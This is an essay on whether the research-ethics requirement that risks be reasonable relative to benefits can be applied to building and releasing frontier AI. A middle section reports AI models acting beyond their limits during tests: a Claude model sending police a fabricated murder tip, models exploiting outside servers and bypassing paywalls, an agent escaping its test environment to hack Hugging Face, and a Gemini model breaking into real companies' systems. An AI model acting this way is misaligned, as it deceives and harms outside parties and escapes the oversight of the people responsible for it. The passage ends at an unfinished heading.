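# The requirement that research risks be reasonable in relation to benefits, and whether it can be applied to frontier AI

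## Where the requirement comes from and what the texts say

In most countries, researchers who want to experiment on people must first get approval from an independent committee, which may approve the study only if its risks are reasonable in relation to its expected benefits. This risk-benefit requirement comes from medicine but now also covers psychology, education and other fields, and it applies to studies of any size. For example, before a company can give a new blood-pressure drug to thirty healthy volunteers, a committee must weigh what could happen to them against what researchers could learn from the trial.

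People disagree about whether a similar requirement should bind the makers of frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The risks of these models fall largely on people who never agreed to bear them. Some critics call releasing the models an experiment on the public, while other people deny that it is research at all. Some propose adapting the research rules to AI, and some think the benefits justify high risk. Most of these positions rely on some version of the risk-benefit requirement, but the versions differ more than a reader would expect from their shared name.

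### Committees, subjects, risks and benefits

In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB); elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. American boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation shared by federal departments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives its current wording in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including at least one whose concerns are mainly scientific, one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific, and one with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not take part in the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved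 but may not approve one that it has refused.

A subject is a living person about whom a researcher gathers information by doing something to them, talking with them, or using private records that identify them. Before the research starts, the subject must normally give informed consent, which means that the researcher discloses the relevant facts, the subject understands them, and the subject agrees without coercion or undue influence. A committee must also approve the study. Consent does not make unreasonable risks acceptable, and researchers must normally obtain it even when the committee has found the risks reasonable.

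The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research's *Belmont Report* (1979) gives the fullest account of what a reviewer compares. It defines "risk" as a possibility of harm, and notes that phrases like "high risk" usually combine how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In the blood-pressure trial, a one-in-fifty chance of fainting might be called a "small" risk because fainting is mild, and a one-in-100,000 chance of liver failure might be called "small" because it is unlikely. The report defines "benefit" as something of positive value to health or welfare, which doesn't express a probability. The usual phrase "risks and benefits" therefore conveys that the harm is uncertain but not that the benefit is too. The report proposes comparing the probability and size of the possible harms with the probability and size of the hoped-for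 benefits. The harms can be physical, psychological, legal, social or economic.

The rules repeatedly use a threshold called minimal risk. A study meets it when the harm or discomfort it may cause is no greater, in probability and magnitude, than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Drawing a little blood would usually qualify, unlike giving people the first dose of a new drug. *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, a National Academies appendix that sets the successive American texts side by side, shows how the definition changed. In 1979 the department proposed to measure risk against the daily lives of "healthy individuals". The final rule of 1981 dropped the word "healthy" and no longer indicated whose daily life sets the standard. When a study is minimal risk, a single experienced reviewer can often approve it without a meeting of the full board,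 and a board can sometimes let researchers proceed without consent.

### The Nuremberg Code

During the Second World War, German physicians and scientists ran experiments on prisoners in concentration camps. Some of them later stood trial at Nuremberg, and the trial produced *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, a list of ten points for judging such experiments. The first and best-known point is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Points 2, 5 and 6 deal with risk and benefit.

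Item 2 of the Nuremberg Code says an experiment should yield "fruitful results for the good of society" that no other method could provide. Item 6 says the risk should never exceed "the humanitarian importance of the problem to be solved". The limit in item 6 therefore rises with the importance of the problem, regardless of the experiment's chance of solving it. Under item 6 alone, a badly designed trial of a cancer drug could justify a great deal of risk because cancer is an important problem. Items 2 and 3 together rule out such a trial, since item 3 requires that the anticipated results justify the experiment. None of the ten points mentions benefit to the subject. That is understandable in a document written to judge people who had used prisoners as experimental material, but it leaves out the ordinary case of a sick person who joins a trial hoping to get better.

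Under item 5, nobody should conduct an experiment where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. This ban applies however great the experiment's humanitarian importance, but its reach depends on the word "will". If thirty volunteers each face a one in 100,000 chance of dying, there is no reason to believe that anyone will die, but if a hundred million people face the same chance, about a thousand deaths are to be expected. The wording of item 5 does not settle whether it covers deaths that are close to certain in the aggregate but very unlikely for each person. This ambiguity hardly matters for a drug trial, but it matters a good deal for a technology that reaches whole populations.

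The Code does not require a review committee. Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment has a personal duty to make sure the subject has consented. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop the experiment if continuing is likely to injure or kill the subject.

### The Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 to 2024

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, set out principles for its own profession in the *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964). The Declaration required the importance of a study's objective to be "in proportion to the inherent risk to the subject", and it required doctors to compare the risks beforehand with foreseeable benefits "to the subject or to others". The weight given to the subject's own benefit depended on the kind of study. Doctors could combine research with treatment only to the extent that the research's therapeutic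 value for the patient justified it. In purely scientific research, the doctor had to remain the protector of the subject's life and health.

This first version was mild in other respects. It called the standards "only a guide" to physicians and left each physician to judge his own study. With patients under treatment, the doctor was to obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology", a weaker requirement than the Nuremberg Code's, which called consent "absolutely essential".

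The 1975 revision of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, made in Tokyo, required researchers to send their protocol (the written plan of the study) to an independent committee for "consideration, comment and guidance", but did not yet require the committee's approval. The revision added that concern for the subject's interests "must always prevail over the interests of science and society", and that doctors should not take part in research unless they believed its hazards to be predictable. They also had to stop any investigation whose hazards turned out to outweigh its potential benefits. Journals were not supposed to publish reports of experiments that broke the declaration's principles.

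In Edinburgh, the World Medical Association (2000) replaced the test of proportion with one that sounded stricter, requiring the importance of the objective to outweigh the "inherent risks and burdens to the subject", especially when the subjects were healthy volunteers. It also replaced the condition that hazards be predictable with one requiring confidence that researchers had adequately assessed the risks and could satisfactorily manage them. A doctor can meet the newer condition with a good monitoring plan even when some hazards are hard to foresee.

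The current text, the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), dates from October 2024 and sets out its main rules on risk and benefit in three paragraphs. Paragraph 16 keeps the 2000 version's requirement that the importance of the objective outweigh the risks and burdens. Paragraph 17 requires researchers to carefully compare, before the study, the predictable risks and burdens to the people and groups involved with the foreseeable benefits to them and to others "affected by the condition under investigation", a narrower group than the "others" in the 1964 version. Paragraph 18 covers studies already under way and is softer than earlier versions. Doctors must now assess whether to continue, modify or immediately stop a study when the risks outweigh the benefits, whereas the 1975 and 2000 versions required them to stop. The ethics committee has become much stronger.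 Researchers need its approval before they start, it must include a member of the general public, and it can suspend a study or withdraw approval.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024), which gives the workgroup's reasons for each paragraph, shows that the core changed little in 2024. In paragraphs 16 to 18, the workgroup mostly replaced "subjects" with "participants" and added "burdens" where the older text had only "risks". It had wanted to include "social value", the worth to society of the knowledge a study should yield, among the purposes of medical research. Many commenters found the term vague, so the workgroup substituted the advancement of "individual and public health". One of the regional meetings for the revision, in Tel Aviv, was on big data, machine learning and AI (*Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*), but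 the adopted text does not mention AI.

Paragraph 7 was more contested. Under it, the purposes of research, including new knowledge and public health, "can never take precedence over" the rights and interests of individual participants. Some commenters urged the workgroup to soften this and others to strengthen it. The workgroup kept the substance, citing the historical abuses that had led to the Declaration. This rule is hard to reconcile with paragraph 16, which, when the objective is important enough, allows a doctor to give thirty healthy people a drug that can only harm them. The workgroup observed that people who have given free and informed consent sometimes join trials that mainly or wholly benefit others. On the most natural reading, consent reconciles the two paragraphs, because the volunteer has made the objective partly her own and the researchers may not go beyond what she accepted.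 If that is right, paragraph 7 is much harder to satisfy for people whom nobody asked for consent.

### The Belmont Report

In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers of the US Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men in rural Alabama. They withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available, so as not to interrupt the project. An assessment of only the study's procedures and their side effects would miss the harm done by withholding treatment.

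The National Research Act, signed on July 12, 1974, created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. The commission had to consider four subjects, including the role of risk-benefit criteria. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, ethicists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. The report is named after the conference center where they met for four days in February 1976, and they deliberated monthly for nearly four years. They settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons is the main basis for the duty to obtain consent, beneficence is the basis for the risk-benefit requirement, and justice governs the choice of subjects.

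Beneficence in this sense is an obligation, though in ordinary speech it can mean an act of kindness. The National Commission expressed it in two rules, "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits, and minimize possible harms". The rules can conflict. The physiologist Claude Bernard had held that one should not injure one person, whatever good might come to others. The commissioners pointed out that doctors cannot avoid harm without first learning what is harmful, and that learning this may expose people to risk. They had no formula for resolving the conflict. They reported that some people thought research inadmissible if it exposed children to more than minimal risk with no prospect of direct benefit to them, while others feared losing research of great value to future children. The commissioners left that question open. They also held that members of society at large share the obligation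 and have to recognize the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge and procedures, which no single project's committee can deal with alone.

The commissioners counted risks and benefits to subjects, their families and society at large. They wrote that effects on the subjects will "normally carry special weight", but that the interests of others may sometimes be enough by themselves to justify the risks, provided that researchers protect the subjects' rights.

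In the report, the commissioners acknowledged that the terms "balanced" and "in a favorable ratio" are metaphors when applied to risks and benefits, and that reviewers will rarely have quantitative techniques available. They still wanted the analysis to be as systematic and non-arbitrary as possible. A reviewer should first check whether the presuppositions of the research are valid, then distinguish the nature, probability and magnitude of each risk as clearly as possible, and then ask whether the investigator's estimates are reasonable given known facts or other studies. The method for estimating the risks should be explicit, especially when a risk can only be described with a vague word like "slight".

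The section on risks and benefits closes with five considerations. Brutal or inhumane treatment of subjects is never justified. Researchers should reduce the risks to those the objective requires, and ask whether they need human subjects at all. When research carries a significant risk of serious impairment, committees should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to the subject or, in rare cases, the fact that the subject is clearly taking part voluntarily. Anyone who wants to involve vulnerable people must show that involving them is appropriate. The consent documents must set out the relevant risks and benefits thoroughly.

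Only the ban on brutality is absolute, and it concerns how researchers treat people, so it sets no maximum on the chance of death. The consideration about serious impairment is the closest to a rule for grave risks. It lists two justifications, benefit to the subject and voluntary participation, and both concern the person who bears the risk. It gives much less support for exposing third parties to a grave risk in order to benefit humanity.

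### The Common Rule criterion, clause by clause

American law had a risk-benefit test before the commission existed. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the predecessor of HHS, issued one on May 30, 1974, six weeks before the National Research Act. As the National Academies reproduce it, the committee had to find the risks to the subject "so outweighed by the sum" of the benefit to the subject and the importance of the knowledge "as to warrant a decision to allow the subject to accept these risks". If *R* is the risk, *B* the subject's benefit and *K* the importance of the knowledge, the committee had to find *B* + *K* greater than *R* by a sufficient margin. The last words of the clause present the committee's decision as permission for the subject to choose.

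In August 1979, four months after the date of the Belmont Report, the department proposed a formula that required risks only to be "reasonable in relation to" the benefits and the knowledge. This dropped the earlier requirement that the sum of the benefits and the knowledge outweigh the risks. The final rule of January 26, 1981 kept the new wording with small additions, including "if any" after the benefits. American regulators relaxed their wording two decades before the World Medical Association tightened its own from "in proportion to" to "outweighs". The American change did not necessarily make committees more permissive. If balance is a metaphor, as the commissioners thought, a committee could probably reach the same verdict under either formula.

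In 1991 fifteen other agencies joined HHS in adopting identical rules, according to AmeriCorps (2022), a federal agency for community service. HHS published a revision in January 2017. It took effect on July 19, 2018, and studies under the new rules had to comply from January 21, 2019. The revision changed a good deal about consent and exemptions but almost nothing in the risk-benefit criterion. The Justice Department was still using the older text in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a page of the government's online code of regulations. The older version of the criterion differs from the new one only in using "for example" instead of "e.g."

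For HHS the criterion stands at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), and each of its clauses settles something.

The requirement begins with the words "risks to subjects", so the comparison leaves out harm to bystanders, the people a study endangers without studying them. Boards must still have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others".

The Common Rule requires that risks to subjects be "reasonable in relation to" any anticipated benefits to those subjects and the importance of the knowledge the research is expected to produce. The clause contains no number or ratio, and it sets no maximum risk that applies regardless of the benefit. A majority of the institutional review board members present at a meeting decides what counts as reasonable.

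The first of the two things is "anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects". Because of "if any", a study that offers its subjects no benefit can still pass. The thirty healthy volunteers have normal blood pressure and no use for the drug, so only the second item, "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result", can justify the risks to them. This phrase is stricter than item 6 of the Nuremberg Code because it counts only the importance of knowledge that the study can reasonably be expected to produce. If a trial is too small to answer its own question, the seriousness of the disease does little to justify it. The sponsor's profits are not counted as a risk or a benefit.

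The next sentence says the board should consider only risks and benefits that "may result from the research", as distinct from those of therapies the subjects would receive anyway. If cancer patients on standard chemotherapy join a trial of an additional drug, the toxicity of the chemotherapy is not a risk of the trial. By the same comparison, the loss of treatment in the Tuskegee study is a risk of the research, because men missed effective treatment they could have had if they had not been in the study.

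The last sentence says boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, such as effects on public policy, as research risks.

A board must find that a study meets this criterion and several others. Risks must be as low as sound design allows, so a researcher cannot defend an avoidable danger by pointing to a large benefit. The selection of subjects must be equitable, and the researcher must seek consent unless the rules allow otherwise. Where appropriate, the study must also include provisions for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy.

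The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* confirms that the revised rule was in force for HHS in June 2026, but the rule may change. In a recent regulatory plan, HHS lists the Common Rule among its deregulatory projects and says it is considering a revision to "modernize and simplify" it. HHS had not yet published its proposal as of September, according to Gill (2026) in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan.

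### Who has to comply

The Common Rule covers research with human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the department has made the policy applicable to that research. In 1979 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a broader requirement, under which any institution that received its research funds would need committee review for all research with human subjects, including studies the department did not fund. The final rule of 1981 did not extend the requirement to those studies.

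A privately funded drug trial still needs review, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and review boards. In 2022 the FDA proposed, in *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards*, to bring those rules closer to the revised Common Rule. The Common Rule does not require review of a privately funded AI company's work, even if that work is legally research on people, unless a department that regulates the research has applied the policy to it. In 2024 the World Medical Association extended the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki from physicians to everyone involved in medical research, including companies. Its workgroup considered widening "medical research" to "health research", or to social and behavioral studies, but decided against it for now.

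| Text | Whose benefits may offset the risk | Risks ruled out whatever the benefit | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Society's; the ten points do not mention benefit to the subject | Death or disabling injury that there is prior reason to expect, with a possible exception for physicians who experiment on themselves | The experimenters personally |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 | The subject's and other people's | No fixed limit | Doctors, for whom it is "only a guide" |
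| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 | The participants' and those of others affected by the condition under study | For people unable to consent, more than minimal risk or burden without likely personal benefit; in trials that withhold the best proven treatment, added risk of serious or irreversible harm from going without it | Everyone involved in medical research, as a matter of professional ethics |
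| Belmont Report, 1979 | The subject's, with special weight, and society's | Brutal or inhumane treatment | Nobody directly; federal departments must follow its principles when they decide what the Common Rule covers |
| Common Rule, 1981 wording, still in force | The subjects', plus the importance of the expected knowledge | None in the general criterion | Institutions and boards, for research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or regulates |

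## Deciding whether building and releasing a frontier model is research on people

Before a review committee weighs risks against benefits, it has to decide whether the project is research on people. A trial that gives a new blood-pressure drug to thirty volunteers clearly is. Building and releasing a frontier model involves many activities, only some of which are research on people. The question is ethical as well as legal, because a company can do something that deserves to be called an experiment without falling under any research regulation.

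### The two definitions and whom they bind

The Common Rule applies only if the activity is research and involves a human subject. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, by Kaushik, Lipton and London, quotes both definitions. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that should hold beyond the case studied. The definition expressly includes development, testing and evaluation. Because of the word "designed", whether an activity is research depends on its purpose. A doctor who tries an unusual dose to help one patient is treating that patient, even if she learns a lot. If she gives the same dose to thirty people to find out what it does to people in general, she is doing research.

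The definition of a human subject requires that the information be "about" the person, whether it comes from dealing with them or from private records that identify them. Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as dealing with them, and private information counts even if the investigator generates it instead of collecting it.

Danger is not part of either definition. A survey about sleep can be research with human subjects. A company may have no human subjects even if it tests explosives next to a village, because it is collecting information about the explosives rather than the villagers, who are bystanders.

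The Common Rule mostly leaves out privately funded companies, though an institution can agree to follow it, as Kaushik and colleagues note. A university group that studies a company's model on a federal grant must submit the study to its review board, and cannot decide for itself that the study is harmless enough to be exempt. This difference can let partners in a joint project avoid ethical demands by placing an activity outside the regulation's scope, which Mollen (2025) calls regulatory arbitrage in *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy.

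The definitions are still worth applying to private companies because some critics want to extend research rules to them, and the definitions determine what the extended rules would cover.

### Five activities

**Training on public text.** A company collects an enormous amount of text, much of it by living people, and adjusts a model until it predicts that text well. The work is systematic, and some of it yields general findings about how models learn. But the company does not intervene in the writers' lives or communicate with them, so they could be subjects only if it handled their identifiable private information. Newspaper columns and public forum posts are not private, so most of this activity falls outside the definition. Using leaked medical records or users' own conversations with a chatbot could bring part of it within the definition. So could inferring private facts about a named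 person, since the definition covers generating such information as well as obtaining it. Mollen cites a related complaint by Metcalf and Crawford that data science researchers can combine databases into a picture far more invasive than any of the original studies, without the law counting this as research on people.

**Paid raters and testers.** Companies pay people to label data, rank a model's answers and try to make it misbehave. Kaushik and colleagues argue that most people who do such work for researchers are not subjects, because the information they provide is not about them. Someone who labels a photograph of a cat, for example, provides information about the photograph. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own studies, so doing the same task should not make a hired worker a subject either.

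In other projects the workers clearly are subjects. One team, for example, paired workers in conversation, asked one to recommend a film to the other, and analyzed which ways of recommending it succeeded. Review boards differ on what counts as research on people. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things or policies may not count, whereas Loyola University's guidance counts nearly any published project that involves interacting with participants. Of 703 papers that used such workers at leading language-processing venues from 2015 to 2020, only 14 described a board's review or exemption.

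It is harder to decide whether testers are research subjects. In a study by Xu and colleagues, workers tried to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot so that the researchers could build a safer one. The information was mostly about the chatbot, but the researchers also classified the offensive language people used, and someone could use this to draw conclusions about particular workers. Weeks of reading violent material could also harm a tester, but that harm is irrelevant to whether the tester is a subject. Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole. If one team collects and releases an anonymized dataset and a second team uses it to study the workers, neither team might need review, although a single team doing both would.

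**Experiments on users.** Suppose a company gives half its users a chatbot that flatters them and the other half one that does not, then compares how often people in each group come back. The company has changed the users' surroundings and recorded information about them, so they fit the definition of a subject better than almost anyone else involved in AI. Whether the experiment counts as research depends on its purpose. It does if the company sets out to learn how flattery affects people's judgment, but the company can call it product testing if it just wants to choose between two versions of its product. The users face the same risk either way. Polonioli and colleagues, whom Mollen quotes, say that the use of human subjects in privately funded tests, "often affecting millions of potentially unaware people", remains unregulated.

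Offering a model to the public is not in itself an investigation. Companies do watch how people use their models and revise the models in response, and users whose conversations a company analyzes may be subjects of that analysis. But some of the worst harm could fall on people who never use the model, such as a pensioner cheated by a swindler who used it, or patients at a hospital that an attacker shuts down with code it wrote. They are bystanders rather than subjects, because the company collects no information about them. The Common Rule's risk-benefit criterion covers risks to subjects, so a board that applied it unchanged to a release would leave out much of what worries the critics.

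**Tests on live websites.** Some tests let a model act on the real internet, where it interacts with people who do not know about the test. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of the best-known case. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

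On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved killing on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the public can send information to the police, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model submitted a message claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The police department said that the tip had ended up as spam and never went to investigators. Anthropic told the department about it on October 7, eleven weeks after the event, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In other cases, Bot Mutiny reports, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers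 and got around restrictions to reach data that the owners offered only for a fee. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

Nobody in the Philadelphia case was a human subject on the ordinary reading of the term. Anthropic was collecting information about its model, while the people at risk were the police, whose time a false lead could have wasted, and the victim's family. If the company had instead sent invented tips to find out how officers handle doubtful evidence, the officers would have been subjects, and a board applying the Common Rule would have had to consider the deception. The officers would have received the same message either way. A definition based on whom the investigator is studying works well in medicine, where the person at risk is nearly always the person under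 study, but badly for a test whose side effects fall on people outside the study.

### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

An American company can say that its tests are not research on people, so the research rules don't apply. The EU's AI Act regulates AI largely as a product, and a company can say that the Act's product rules don't apply to the same kind of test because the test is research.

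Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. *Recital 25* says the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research, and extends the exclusion to product-oriented work. The European Commission's public guide, *Scope and objectives*, also says the regulation does not cover research and prototyping before release.

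*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* says the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which it describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and the authorities' prior approval. That description fits a planned trial, but when a model breaks out of a closed test, there are no participants and nobody has approved anything. It is therefore unclear whether the escape counts as unapproved real-world testing or as laboratory work that went wrong.

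The question became urgent in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

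Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

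The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duties of companies with advanced models apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two statements are easy to reconcile for a model that a company eventually sells, since the company's duties could then extend back over the model's whole development, but harder to reconcile for a research model that never goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act depends on product-law concepts such as "placing on the market".

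Internal use may decide whether a model is exempt from the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and points out that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. On that reading, the exemption covers a model still under test but not one that staff already use for their daily work.

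For a model that nobody has yet sold or used, Scannell's argument seems stronger. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to regulate such tests, but it doesn't show that the existing text does so. The Commission's case is stronger if the company had already started using the model internally. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Even if the Commission prevails, companies won't need anything like a review committee's approval. The Act requires them to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models, but it doesn't require an independent body to find beforehand that the benefits justify the remaining risks.

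### Whether it is an experiment on the public

This leaves open whether people exposed to a new technology deserve the kind of protection that research subjects get. Some philosophers and sociologists have long thought that they do. In 1983 Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, described the introduction of technology as a social experiment. Engineers cannot fully predict what a new technology will do once society takes it up, so they ought to watch its effects closely and be able to stop. The comparison with medicine also raises the question of whether the people exposed have consented. In 1994 Krohn and Weyer described society as a laboratory, and Van de Poel has since developed the idea of technology as a social experiment into a list of conditions that a responsible experiment should meet. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, writes that describing technology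 this way is meant to draw attention to uncertainty and to the need to learn from it.

Linnet Taylor applies the idea to AI in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. She calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Software companies used to release finished versions, but many now keep a product in permanent trial and observe its users in real time. Her other examples include biometric and payment systems tested in refugee camps, and rent-free housing for families who serve as marketing research subjects. She says the effects of generative AI already include students cheating and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. She adds that the experiment no longer has a boundary, because companies build the models into applications that people can hardly avoid.

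Her examples do not all support the same conclusion. In the refugee camps and the free housing, somebody set out to study people, so the case for treating them as research subjects is strong. Companies did not release chatbots to find out whether lawyers would cite invented cases. Society discovered that effect only through use, which makes the release an experiment in Martin and Schinzinger's sense, but a review board would not recognize it as one.

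Some critics object that writers have stretched "experiment" until it no longer distinguishes anything. Peterson holds that it is essentially irrelevant whether a new technology counts as an experiment. If a company exposes people to an unreasonable danger, it wrongs them whether or not anyone calls it an experimenter, and if the danger is reasonable, the label gives them no new grounds for complaint. Peterson's point is hard to answer if the question is only whether a release is permissible. The label is more useful for deciding what a company owes people afterwards, because people expect an experimenter to record what happens and to stop if it goes badly, which they do not usually expect of a shopkeeper.

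The philosopher Peter Kroes bases his objection on control. In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system under study, sets the conditions, and can start or end the trial. A technology in use is part of a larger system that includes operators, laws and institutions, and nobody controls that whole system from outside. The people in it have their own reasons for acting, and may go on strike or ignore a protocol. The makers also keep changing the technology, so it becomes unclear what anyone is testing. Kroes therefore urges caution about applying principles from medicine, such as informed consent, to new technologies.

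The description fits frontier models rather well. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and may revise it many times in a year, but it cannot recall one whose files thousands of people have already downloaded. Still, this argument is better at settling whether the word applies than at settling the ethics. A hazardous process that nobody can stop once it has begun calls for more care beforehand. Kroes himself mentions the Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test that got out of control.

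A company could also reply that release is ordinary commerce. Makers of phones and kitchen appliances learn from their customers without asking an ethics committee, and liability and consumer protection laws protect those customers. This argument is convincing for most of what a chatbot does, because people choose to use it and a disappointing answer does them little harm. It is much less convincing for harm to people who are not customers, and for dangers that the seller cannot describe in advance. Drugs are commercial products too, and governments require trials before companies may sell them.

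Mollen's argument concerns research in places where people already live, work or spend time online, such as trials of self-driving cars on public roads and comparisons of two versions of a website. It does not depend on calling every new technology an experiment. He says such research ties using a place to taking part in a study. If the police try out a crowd-control system in a nightlife street, anyone who wants to go there must also take part in the trial. Someone who refuses loses access to the street, whereas a volunteer who turns down a laboratory study loses nothing she had before.

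Mollen then asks what could justify holding such research to lower standards when private companies or public bodies carry it out. He argues that their research is not reliably safer, since one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The setting does not explain the difference, because academics also do research outside the lab, and neither do the aims, because regulated and unregulated researchers alike pursue profit, social goals and curiosity. He is also unpersuaded by the argument that university scientists have professional duties that corporate researchers lack, though he admits that this part of his case is inconclusive. He concludes that real-world research needs its own ethical guidelines and independent oversight. He doubts that the existing rules could simply be extended, since researchers often cannot obtain consent or let people withdraw without severely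 altering the research, and may not be able to identify everyone affected.

In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen argues that models also have to be studied in use. Standard tests tend to look for abilities that researchers already know about, and the results may not carry over to a school or an office. Some effects, such as job losses, do not show up in the model at all. Mollen wants research on models in use to follow ethics rules. His case is weakest on whether such rules prevent harm. He concedes that he has not shown that they do, and that there is little evidence either way.

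### Whether research deserves stricter rules than practice

All these proposals assume that the stricter rules for research are right, at least in medicine, which some scholars doubt. A scientist needs a committee's approval to interview people, but a journalist can ask the same questions without it. Hansson calls the difficulty of justifying such differences the boundary problem of research ethics.

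The usual justification for reviewing research is that a doctor acts for her patient, while a researcher exposes the patient to risk partly for the sake of other people. The researcher's interests and the patient's can diverge, so someone independent should check. This is a good reason to review research, but it doesn't justify exempting commerce, because a company that releases a product also acts largely for its own benefit.

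Regulating only the people who are trying to learn something also has a disadvantage. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, reports 16 studies of how the public sees such experiments, with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from a procedure in which doctors insert a tube into a large vein. Some participants read that the director had the safety precautions printed on the back of every doctor's badge. Others read that the director put them on posters in the treatment rooms. A third group read that the director assigned patients at random to one arrangement or the other, planning to adopt whichever saved more lives. Participants then rated how appropriate the decision was.

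People often rated the comparison as inappropriate even though they found either policy acceptable when the director imposed it on everyone. Meyer and colleagues found this across nine domains, including self-driving vehicle design and poverty reduction. The effect was just as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals. Some participants seemed to think that the director needed consent to apply a policy to half the patients but not to apply it to all of them, and some seemed to assume that experts already knew which policy worked. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

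The finding is not universal. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked about experiments by companies and found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst condition. The difference may be due to how each team measured objection. Surveys of this kind measure attitudes and cannot establish what is right, but the argument from the hospital case does not depend on the survey. If the badge and the poster are both acceptable, assigning patients to one or the other exposes nobody to anything unacceptable, and it is the only one of the three decisions that lets the director learn which works better.

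An AI company could face the same choice on a larger scale. Suppose lawmakers extended the Common Rule to private companies and kept its definitions. A company that wanted to try a less cautious model on one user in a hundred, and publish what it learned about how people respond, might need a board's approval. It could release the same model to all its users without approval if it did not set out to learn anything general. The rule would discourage the small trial but not the full release. However, the badge and the poster were harmless, and a frontier model may not be. If releasing the model is too dangerous, doing so as part of a careful comparison does not make it acceptable. A rule that avoided both mistakes would require review based on how much risk a company imposes and on whom, whether or not the company means to learn from it.

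## Identifying the risks and reducing them

A committee reviewing research on people first identifies the risks. It then makes the researchers remove any the study doesn't need, and weighs only the remaining risks against the benefits. Reviewers using the checklist in Michigan State University's *Risk Benefit Ratio* likewise consider the benefits only after asking how far the study's design reduces the risks.

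### Removing unnecessary risk

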